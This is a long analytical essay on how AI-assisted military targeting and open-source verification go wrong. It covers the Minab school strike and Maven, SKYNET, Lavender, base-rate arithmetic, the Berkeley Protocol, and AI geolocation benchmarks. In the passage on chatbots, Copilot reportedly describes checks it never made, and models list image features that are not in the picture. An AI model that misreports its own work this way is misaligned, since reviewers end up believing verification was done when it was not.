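Soon after the strike, critics blamed AI, and the Pentagon looked into whether Maven had played a part, as Democracy Now! reported. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame instead. They said analysts missed subtle changes in satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

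Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the internal review, that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the places it recommended for attack on the first day. The officials said that some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab. Maven had also cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

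Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The former general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision. His view is consistent with Bloomberg, which did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

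These accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines. Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon "blames AI", but the Pentagon has published no such finding, and the article lists AI as one of three failures. People could have left the record uncorrected, as Albergotti's sources say, and other people could then have relied on software that used the record, as Bloomberg's sources say. This could have happened without the software malfunctioning.

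If Maven took the site's label from the database, it would have recommended the building whether it was now a barracks or a school. The recommendation would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add nothing to the old record. Anyone who thought Maven had confirmed the record would have been counting the same evidence twice, much as the reviewers did in Belgrade. If, as Palantir's statement suggests, detecting bad intelligence was not Maven's job, staff who expected it to do so were relying on a check that nobody was making.

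Reports still conflict on the software's role in selecting this site. Albergotti wrote that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that planners would have selected a fixed site like this one in advance. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended it. They are better placed to know because they were involved in the review, but outsiders would need to see the inquiry itself or Maven's logs to be sure what the software contributed.

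AI could plausibly have prevented the strike, depending on what people had asked it to do. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or searched public listings, would probably have found signs of a school. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. Suppose such a check flags 90% of the sites that are now civilian and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a list of 1,000 targets that includes ten civilian sites, it would flag nine of the civilian sites and about 50 military ones. Analysts could then closely examine about 59 sites instead of 1,000, but they would still miss one civilian site unless something else led them to it.

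Such a check can also miss a school, because public maps cover some towns poorly and may not show a new school for years. Passing the check makes a site safer to treat as military only if a school there would probably have appeared on the maps.

### What the US military changed afterwards

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. CENTCOM also strengthened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before a strike, and added more open-source evidence about nearby civilian activity. Palantir described the new functions as a way to catch inaccuracies "that human review missed".

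Erfan treats the update as fixing the exact gap investigators had found. The update suggests that such a check was technically possible within months, and so perhaps before the war. It does not prove that Palantir was at fault, since a company can add a safeguard that was never part of its task. There are no public figures on how many stale records the new functions catch or how often they raise false alarms.

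Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, and Pentagon officials say that it does not add or remove targets on its own. If it flags a building as a school and nobody changes the official entry, the next planner who consults the database without Maven will still see the building listed as a military site. Similarly, the 2019 note did not reach the people choosing targets because they were using a different system from the one that held it.

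## How separate errors add up to a false identification

Wrong matches, copied reports, inflated confidence and old records can all affect the same target file. How much harm they do together depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the people examined who are targets. When that share is very small, even a good test flags more non-targets than targets.

Suppose software examines 100,000 people, of whom 100 are targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 targets and 999 other people, so only 8% of the people it flags are targets. A commander who hears of a "1% error rate" might assume that 1% of the flagged people are not targets, when the actual figure is 92%. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

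The 1% is a false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets who are wrongly flagged. To judge one flagged person, the commander needs to know what share of flagged people are not targets.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 targets and about ten of the 999 other people that the first test flagged, so 89% of the people flagged by both tests would be targets. If it makes the same mistakes as the first test, the figure stays at 8%.

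### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 leaked slides from June 2012 about a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to find phones whose owners travelled and made calls like known couriers. Its program, SKYNET, used records of where and when about 55 million phones connected to the network. These records were secret, but the arithmetic is the same for open-source evidence.

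The NSA had only seven known courier phones. Its analysts held back each one in turn, trained the program on the rest, and tested whether it could pick out the held-back phone from 100,000 random ones. When they set it to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After they also trained it on phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

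Across 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false alarms, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated. Even 0.008% means about 4,400. The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were, so the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers depends on a guess:

| Courier phones among the 55 million | Share correct at 0.18% false alarms | Share correct at 0.008% false alarms |
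|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

The error rates are uncertain. The lower false-alarm rate amounts to eight phones out of 100,000. The data scientist Patrick Ball criticised the NSA for testing on so few known couriers. If a program finds four of seven phones, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The NSA also assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to an innocent person. If a few belonged to couriers, the real false-alarm rate was slightly lower.

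The program performed far better than chance. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already under surveillance, 46 times as many as a random selection would contain. The other 94 could have included unknown couriers, innocent people or both.

Among phones that had been taken to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide also gave his number on a US terrorist watch list. Zaidan denies any association with al-Qaeda, and his job required him to travel to meet militants. An analyst could have thought the score and the watch-list entry confirmed each other, although both might have resulted from the same contacts Zaidan made as a journalist.

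The slides do not show that SKYNET chose people to kill, though some critics assumed it did. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), for example, called its output a "death-sentence" for anyone it labelled a terrorist. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* said it was much more likely that such programs gave analysts one source of information among several.

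That reply makes sense mathematically. At the lower false-alarm rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6,250. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, it raises the probability that a phone's user is a courier from about 0.002% to 10%. Independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 80 would then raise it to 90%. The flag alone is a good reason to investigate someone, but it would be a terrible reason to attack them because about nine in ten flagged people would not be couriers.

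Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018, the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims for lack of standing (*Zaidan v. Trump*). The judge called the connection between SKYNET and a kill list "mere speculation" and noted that Zaidan had not alleged that anyone SKYNET listed had been the target of a strike. But the judge was assessing Zaidan's complaint and had no evidence of how the NSA had used the program. The public still does not know whether the agency improved it, dropped it or relied on it in a strike.

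### Lavender's reported 10% error rate

The 10% error figure often quoted for Israel's Lavender system is a share of the people the system marked, unlike SKYNET's false-alarm rates. It comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use.

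The reported 10% is therefore the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, or about 3,700 of 37,000. If Lavender had instead flagged 10% of everyone who was not a militant, it would have marked more than 200,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

A later leak allows a rough comparison between Lavender and SKYNET. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described an Israeli list of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active militants, about one in 48 residents. If that was the true number and Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% in SKYNET's first test. On these figures, about 90% of the people Lavender flagged would have been militants, while only about 0.5% of those SKYNET flagged would have been couriers, assuming there were 1,000 couriers.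 Almost all of the difference comes from the base rate. The list is Israel's own, and the reporters could not verify the documents behind it.

The 10% error rate may not have applied to everyone Lavender marked. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose a strict threshold flags 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000, 40% of them wrongly. The overall error rate would then be 24%, even though the original sample gave an accurate rate for the strict threshold.

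The definition of a militant also changed. The officers said that the training data included civil defence workers and that Lavender at times marked police officers too. Checkers looking for members of Hamas's military wing would count such a person as a mistake, but checkers looking for anyone affiliated with Hamas might not.

Errors could also arise after Lavender had scored a person correctly. One officer said the most common mistakes involved phones that a militant had given to a relative or someone else. If Lavender was right about 90% of the original owners and 5% of the phones had changed hands, 85.5% of the phones would lead to the right person.

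Israel denies much of this account. The IDF, Israel's military, told The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF also said it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an IDF statement that Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims.

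If the IDF is right, the 10% error rate applies to possible targets before analysts checked them. If the analysts had caught half of the 3,700 mistakes and approved everyone else, about 5% of the approved targets would have been wrong. But the officers described much more superficial checks than that.

The 2025 article does not settle the question. It reported that by May of that year, the Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. The army confirmed that the database existed and at first did not dispute the figures, but later called them incorrect. The article does not mention Lavender. Its estimate that at least 83% of the dead were civilians is not an error rate for identification, because a strike can hit the intended militant and also kill his family.

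Older Israeli counts relied partly on commanders' estimates. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". An army that keeps records this way can't measure its error rate, because it records each false identification as a success.

### The complete calculation for the compound

The walled compound shows how several errors combine in a single file. All the numbers are invented. Fusion software treats the five posts about men unloading weapons there as independent, with the same prior odds and likelihood ratio as before, and displays a 98% probability that the compound is a weapons store. An analyst then makes three corrections:

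| Correction | Calculation | Probability of a weapons store |
|---|---|---|
| None | odds of 1/20 × 4⁵, or 51 to 1 | 98% |
| The five posts have one origin | odds of 1/20 × 4, or 1 to 5 | 17% |
| There is an 80% chance that the posts concern this building | 0.8 × 16.7% + 0.2 × 4.8% | 14% |
| There is a 30% chance that a store has since changed use | 0.7 × 14.3% | 10% |

Of 100 compounds like this one, about 90 would be harmless.

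The third row assumes that posts about another building are no evidence about this one, so a wrong match returns the probability to the base rate of 4.8%. That assumption might be false if armed groups often use neighbouring buildings. But even if a post about the house next door were as incriminating for the compound as a post about the compound itself, the probability would rise only from 14% to 17%.

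The last row assumes that stores can become civilian but civilian compounds never become stores. If 2% of civilian compounds had become stores, the final probability would be 12%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption in the example | Alternative | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| One store for every 20 other compounds | One compound in 1,000 is a store | 0.2% |
| Each post has a likelihood ratio of 4 | The ratio is 2 | 6% |
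| The posts have one origin | Five people saw the weapons separately | 56% |
| An 80% chance of the right building | Certainty | 12% |
| A 30% chance of changed use | No change | 14% |

The shared origin appears to cause nearly all of the fall from 98% to 10%, but partly because the analyst corrected for it first. With five real witnesses, the doubts about the building and its current use would still reduce 98% to 56%. These doubts matter more when the rest of the evidence is strong.

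### When multiplying accuracies misleads

A common shortcut for estimating overall accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of the stages. If five stages are each right 95% of the time, this gives a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance that all five are right. Some critics of language models argue similarly that if each token (a word or part of one) has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer will be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

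*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects that models can correct earlier mistakes, that errors are not independent, and that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context. If nine tokens in 100 matter and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer will be sound 91% of the time. The paper combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has measured all the parts of its model together. It is about text, but the same objections apply to target files, where dating a post to Tuesday instead of Monday, for example, will rarely change how a building is identified.

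Multiplying the accuracy rates of the stages overstates the final error when later checks catch mistakes. Of 1,000 files that pass through the five stages, 774 will be right and 226 wrong. Suppose a reviewer then rejects 80% of the wrong files and none of the right ones. About 45 wrong files remain, so about 95% of the approved files are right.

That improvement disappears if the reviewer and the earlier stages share a source of error. A reviewer who relies on a circular check, like the one before the Belgrade bombing, might catch none of the 226 wrong files. Accuracy would then stay at 77%, though everyone involved would believe it was 95%.

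A shared cause can also make every stage less accurate at once. Suppose the 95% figures come from tests on clear, recent images, and old images reduce the accuracy of each stage to 85%. The chance that all five stages are right would then be only 44%.

Shared causes of error can also make the result better than multiplication predicts. If the same 5% of files cause errors at every stage and the rest cause none, 95% of the files will be right, instead of the 77% that multiplication predicts. To know whether multiplication overstates or understates accuracy, someone has to test the whole process on the same files.

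The shortcut also leaves out the base rate. Suppose the whole process correctly classifies 77% of weapons stores and 77% of other compounds. If there is one store for every 20 other compounds, only about 15% of the compounds it flags will be stores.

### Carrying probabilities forward

Errors can also build up when each stage passes on its best guess as a fact. In the compound example, there is an 80% chance that the posts concern this building and a 70% chance that a store there has not changed use. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, but if the file records only that, the next analyst will not know to correct for either uncertainty.

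If the two guesses are independent, both are right 56% of the time. With a third guess that is 80% likely to be right, all three are right only 45% of the time. The file would then probably contain at least one mistake, even though each stage chose the more likely answer.

The remedy is to pass on the probabilities from each step to the next. *Generalized Bayesian Record Linkage and Regression with Exact Error Propagation* (Steorts, Tancredi and Liseo, 2018) does this for linked databases. It treats each record as a possibly distorted copy of the facts about an unknown person. Each field is correct with probability 1 − α. Otherwise, its value is drawn at random, with each value's chance in proportion to how common it is. The program jointly estimates α and which records belong together from the data.

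The program draws many possible sets of links instead of choosing one, with the more probable sets appearing more often. It repeats the later analysis for each set, so the final result reflects the uncertainty about the links. For the compound, 8,000 of 10,000 draws might link the posts to this building. The probability of a weapons store would be 17% in those draws and 4.8% in the other 2,000. The average is 14%, as in the table.

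The method also lets the later analysis revise the links. In simplified form:

probability of a set of links and a conclusion ∝ fit to the identifying fields × fit to the remaining data × prior probability

Suppose a video of weapons is equally likely, judging by location alone, to show compound A or compound B. If A has a 50% prior probability of being a weapons store and B has 5%, the probability that the video shows A is 91%. Prior beliefs about the compounds therefore affect which one the video is matched to. Steorts and colleagues report that this kind of feedback improved the linking of records in their experiments on synthetic data.

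The feedback is sound only if the 50% comes from evidence other than the video. If analysts suspected A because someone had already matched the same video to it, they would be counting the video twice. A single model containing all the evidence can avoid this, but separate programs that exchange only their conclusions may not.

Carrying probabilities forward does not make them correct. If the chance that the posts concern the compound is really 50% instead of 80%, the final probability should be about 7%, not 10%. The linking model can also be overconfident about brothers, as the Fellegi–Sunter model can. But an analyst who later learns of such a problem can change the probability and recalculate, which isn't possible if the file records only "yes".

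### Error counts at scale

Even if the stated 98% confidence is well calibrated, 2% of the identifications will be false. Over 1,000 targets, that means 20 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 600 million. At the reported pace of about 340 targets a day in Iran, this rate would produce about seven false identifications a day.

One officer told +972 Magazine that in the Israeli campaign "mistakes were treated statistically". Another source said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. If 10% of them were wrongly identified, that one decision affected about 120 misidentified people, not counting anyone who lived with them.

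A military that identifies more targets must lower its error rate to keep the number of errors from rising. If it went from 1,000 targets to 13,000, it would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.15% to keep the average at 20 errors.

The average can also hide errors that occur together. Suppose nine campaigns in ten have no false identifications, while the tenth relies on an outdated database and has 200 among its 1,000 targets. The average is still 20 per campaign. Five campaigns in a row would have no false identifications 59% of the time, so such a run would be weak evidence that the next target list was sound.

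## How open-source investigators verify a claim

Journalists and human rights investigators run into the same errors as targeting staff and have written down how to catch them. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the most detailed guide, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), for people who gather evidence of war crimes and other abuses. The protocol divides the work into six phases: searching, first assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat the cycle as each finding raises new questions.

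### From a saved copy to a published doubt

Investigators save an item early, because platforms delete violent footage and users edit or remove posts. For evidence in court, the Protocol sets a minimum of the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It also recommends a hash, a string of characters that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the investigator collected, though the file may already have been fake when someone posted it. Saving an item doesn't catch errors by itself, but it lets other people check the work after the original disappears.

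The next step is to find where the item first appeared. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture or video frame, which disproves claims based on recycled footage and helps trace copies to one origin. For example, Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that people had shared an older video as footage of an incident at a US air base in England on 13 November. AAP's *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* traced a video of supposed air strikes to an Instagram post whose caption included the prompt for an AI tool. The Protocol advises calling the earliest result the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an older copy or shared it privately. For the same reason, failing to find an older copy makes a claim more likely but does not prove it.

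Geolocation means matching features in a picture to a map or satellite image, and it is the step that catches misassociation. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes how a journalist located the Minab school within two days of the strike. The journalist ran screenshots from a video of the damaged building through three search engines and found no copy older than 28 February. A source had said the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The journalist searched that street on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about half an hour and found the rough location from the large trees and the building's outline. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the trees, kerb pattern and building to a satellite image, which helped the journalist confirm the exact spot.

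Geolocation also exposed a false explanation of the strike. Some accounts that support restoring Iran's monarchy blamed a failed rocket launch from the base and posted a photograph of the supposed launch. Another investigator found that the photograph came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. It showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab.

Establishing the time, or chronolocation, often relies on shadows:

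tangent of the sun's height above the horizon = height of object / length of shadow

If a 3-metre pole casts a 3-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees up. At a known place, the sun is at that height at most twice on a given day, and the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. Investigators can use this to catch a false time of day or a wrong season, but not to tell whether a video is from this year or last, because the sun follows almost the same path on the same date every year. To catch old footage, they need something at the site that has changed since, such as a new wall.

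Examining the source helps investigators catch lies and grudges. The Protocol suggests checking whether a person's other posts fit with being in the place they describe, who funds them, and whether they have links to a party in the conflict. In the Minab case, some accounts shared a screenshot in which Iran's Revolutionary Guard supposedly admitted bombing the school by mistake. They said it came from an official Iranian channel, but the journalist Jasper Nathaniel traced it to a pro-monarchy Telegram channel.

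Investigators then look for independent evidence, such as a second video from another angle or a satellite image. This guards against what the Protocol calls circular reporting, in which reports rely on one another. Independent evidence matters even when the video is genuine, recent and shows the right compound, because one report leaves the probability of a weapons store at 17%.

Having another person repeat the work catches individual mistakes. It works especially well for geolocation because there are so many possible wrong answers that two people who are both wrong will rarely choose the same one. Suppose two people work independently, each finds the right building 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 20 similar buildings. They will both be right in 81% of cases and choose the same wrong building in only 0.05%, so when they agree, they are almost certainly right.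 But suppose the second person sees the first person's answer, always accepts it when it is right, and accepts it half the time when it is wrong. Then, when they agree, they are right only about 95% of the time.

New Lines Magazine reports that the journalist and two other people independently reached the same coordinates in Minab. However, the journalist had found only the rough location before seeing the match on Telegram, so the confirmation was not fully independent. The agreement also covers only the location. All three people worked from the same video, so they cannot corroborate one another on who caused the damage.

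Finally, investigators publish their doubts. Under the Protocol, written reports should describe gaps and uncertainties and include contrary evidence. The article on Minab left open who had carried out the strike because the journalist had no weapon fragments or footage of the impact. Publishing such doubts prevents the overconfidence that results when a word like "possible" is dropped, and shows other investigators what evidence is still missing.

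### The Admiralty system

Intelligence services have a code for doubts about a report. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version today. An analyst gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
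| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

An implausible story from a trusted informant might get A5, and a well-supported story from a known liar might get E1. An account that nobody has used before gets an F, so the letter will add no information for many eyewitness posts. The top number, 1, depends largely on confirmation by other sources. If an analyst mistakes a copy for a separate source, the report can get a 1, and the next reader will see the high grade but not that one source was counted twice.

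Analysts are supposed to grade a source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the number) separately, but Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review evidence that analysts often don't. In a 1968 study by Baker and colleagues, most grades paired a letter with its matching number, as in A1, B2 or C3. Later research suggested that people use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources should provide more true reports. But if an analyst bases the number only on the letter, a reviewer who treats "B2" as two independent reasons to trust a report is counting the source's reliability twice.

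Readers also interpret the code inconsistently. In 1975 Samet gave US army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, these probabilities contradicted their choice of camp or were equal for both camps.

Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and 175 people from outside the profession, to use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate information with various grades. The analysts rated E1 above A5 when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" seems to have drawn attention to the source.

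Studies disagree on whether conflicting grades make analysts less consistent. Mandel and colleagues found in 2023 that analysts who rated the same grades twice were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues used a newer formula to measure consistency and found that analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. The older formula tends to give larger errors for ratings near the middle of the scale, and the newer one gives slightly larger errors for extreme ratings. Matching grades such as A1 and E5 get the most extreme ratings, so the choice of formula could explain part of either result.

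The code also has only one letter for the source, although a claim may pass from a witness to a poster, a translator and a language model. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a remedy from Islamic scholars who assessed sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Everyone who passes on a claim gets a grade, the weakest grade limits the whole chain, and independent chains can raise the claim's grade. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, this rule held back every claim that had passed through a rejected transmitter. But when the system had to learn the grades from past mistakes, it failed to identify the worst of four transmitters, which had appeared too rarely to grade. New social media accounts would pose the same problem.

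Airwars publishes uncertain numbers as ranges, such as 95 to 111 people injured in Minab. The group also grades each alleged incident of civilian harm as a whole. An incident is "confirmed" if an armed force accepts responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and a strike nearby is likely, and "weak" if there is only one source. It is "contested" if sources blame different forces, and "discounted" if the evidence suggests that the dead were fighters or that someone else was responsible. These grades are easier to apply consistently than "usually reliable", because they depend mostly on things a reader can check. They can also understate the evidence, because an incident with dozens of witnesses will stay at "fair" if the attacker says nothing.

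Neither system gives a probability. A B2 report might correspond to a likelihood ratio of 2 or of 20, and someone would have to choose the value for the fusion software.

### How well AI can locate a photograph

AI has become very good at proposing where a photograph was taken. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat as saying that models had "improved dramatically" since 2023 but that people still had to check the results. Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025, using 25 of its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes Bellingcat's repeat of the trial two months later, with 24 models and 20 of the photographs. Google's AI Mode came first, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high and placed a Dutch beach hotel in France. The sample is small, but the results show why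 users should retest a model after an update.

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) compared models with three champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street photographs. The best models named the right country 88% to 91% of the time, and the champions 90% to 97%. The models were worse at explaining their answers. On a 100-point measure of agreement with a champion's reasons, the champions averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 44. Models often stated a conclusion first and then listed features to justify it, sometimes including features that were not in the picture. A reviewer could not rely on such a list to learn why the model chose that place.

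Accuracy can also vary by region. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Letting the models search the web did not reliably help when a picture contained few clues.

Naming a country is much easier than telling one building from its neighbour. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested the harder task by showing five models a street photograph and asking whether someone had taken it within 150 metres of a named place. The false places were between 150 metres and 6 kilometres away. Dividing the share of true claims a model accepted by the share of false ones gives the likelihood ratio of a "yes":

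| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | False acceptances with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 13% | 3.6 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 35% | 2.7 | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44% | 19% | 2.4 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70% | 44% | 1.6 | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 61% | 1.3 | 65% |

The results were much worse when the named place was close to the true one. The paper's figures imply that, at 150 to 300 metres, Gemini accepted about 79% of false claims and Opus 5 about 35%. At that distance, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for Gemini and 1.4 for Opus 5, so it barely helps to distinguish a compound from a similar one two streets away.

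Stated confidence was a poor guide to error for most of these models. Across all five, 84% of false acceptances had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Only Opus 5 usually gave low confidence when it wrongly answered "yes", so a confidence threshold could filter out most of its false acceptances. Newer models from the same companies may do better.

A caption can also mislead a model. In a second test, the prompt included a true but vague hint, such as "I took this photo near" a place up to 6 kilometres away. For photographs that models could seldom locate without a hint, the typical answer was about as far from the true location as the hinted place was, which is the result that repeating the hint would give. Warning the models that the hint might be inaccurate raised the share of good answers from 55% to 59% for recognisable photographs and made no clear difference for the others. The journalist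 in Minab also started from a hint, but accepted the location only after the trees and the building matched.

A model's suggestion can still save an investigator hours, because comparing a suggested building with a satellite image takes minutes, while searching a whole city for it is slow. A model that is often wrong can be useful for finding candidates if a person checks each one. These results give much less support for letting a model do the checking.

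### Old, altered and synthetic footage

Chatbots have done badly at tracing photographs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven of them ten press photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated.

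When a chatbot got a photograph's location wrong, that mistake often led it to the wrong date and photographer too. One photograph showed floods in Valencia, Spain, and included a person in a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Grok gave the shirt too much weight, combined it with signs that the scene was in Europe, and concluded that the floods were in Venice. Copilot described checks it had never made, including reading the camera data from a screenshot that contained none. A reviewer who read such a description in a target file could believe that someone had already done the verification.

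These are 2025 results, but similar mistakes continued in 2026. DW found that, after the Minab strike, Grok wrongly linked footage of the school to a 2014 attack in Pakistan. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots repeated false claims about fake images and wars, even after it had published corrections. In September, people asked chatbots about an altered photograph of a White House dinner. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said it had too little evidence. These cases show that the answer can depend on which chatbot someone asks, but they don't show how often current models are wrong, because fact-checkers tend to write about failures.

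### What transfers to targeting

Targeting staff could use most of these steps, especially for planned targets. Staff with only hours to deal with a moving target could not complete every step, but they could record which ones they skipped.

An investigator with weak evidence can wait, or publish a claim as "unverified" and correct it later. The owner of the account that mistook a Yemeni quarry for a base could apologise, but nobody can reverse a strike. Investigators also tend to work after an attack, when videos show people searching the ruins and relatives name the dead. Before an attack, military staff have to judge an intact building, often from above. Success at verifying past strikes is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would identify future targets correctly.

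Military officers can fairly say that they have evidence investigators lack, such as drone video, intercepted calls and informants. A claim that looks unverified to a journalist may be well supported by classified evidence. For example, an informant might know what is in the crates, which geolocation can't show. Waiting to verify a claim can also lead to deaths if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire. The Protocol allows investigators to verify public material with confidential sources.

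Secret evidence still needs the same checks, as the Kabul strike showed. Outsiders cannot repeat the work when the evidence is secret, but a second team with security clearance could if it had not seen the first team's conclusion.

Secrecy can also hide a shared origin. Secret evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 45, and an origin separate from the neighbour's video, to raise the probability of a weapons store from 17% to 90%. If the military's informant is the same neighbour, an analyst who sees only the informant's code name has no way to tell that the classified report and the public post come from one person.

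## Whether human review catches the errors

A reviewer's approval is one more report about the target, and it can rest on the same source as the others. If a reviewer approves 90% of files about real weapons stores and 30% of files about harmless compounds, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability for the walled compound from the corrected 10% to 25%. But a reviewer who reads only the software's summary will approve both kinds of file equally often if the summary looks equally convincing for both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 10% no matter how many such reviewers approve the file.

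For an approval to raise the probability that a compound is a real store from 10% to 90%, the reviewer would have to be 81 times as likely to approve a real store as a harmless compound. A reviewer who approved 81% of the real stores and only 1% of the harmless compounds would meet that standard, but doing so would require evidence that the software lacked or misread.

### Why reviewers miss errors

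Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer makes an error of commission if they see a playground in an image but approve the target because the software labels it a barracks. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when staff assume the software would have flagged an outdated record.

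Even without AI, people interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, and this confirmation bias contributed to the Kabul strike. A reviewer may also lack the time to open the images.

An approval looks the same in a target file whether the reviewer was rushed, already convinced or misinformed, but each problem needs a different remedy. More time helps a rushed reviewer, but it may only give one who is already convinced longer to collect innocent details that seem to fit. Training people to doubt AI does not correct a false belief that came from an informant.

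Changing one condition at a time can show why reviewers miss errors. If they catch an error when they have ten minutes instead of one, they lacked time. If they make the same mistake when a colleague supplies the label instead of the AI, the cause is not specific to machines.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets did the task in May 2025, and the public group had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

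Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

| | Cadets | Public |
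|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
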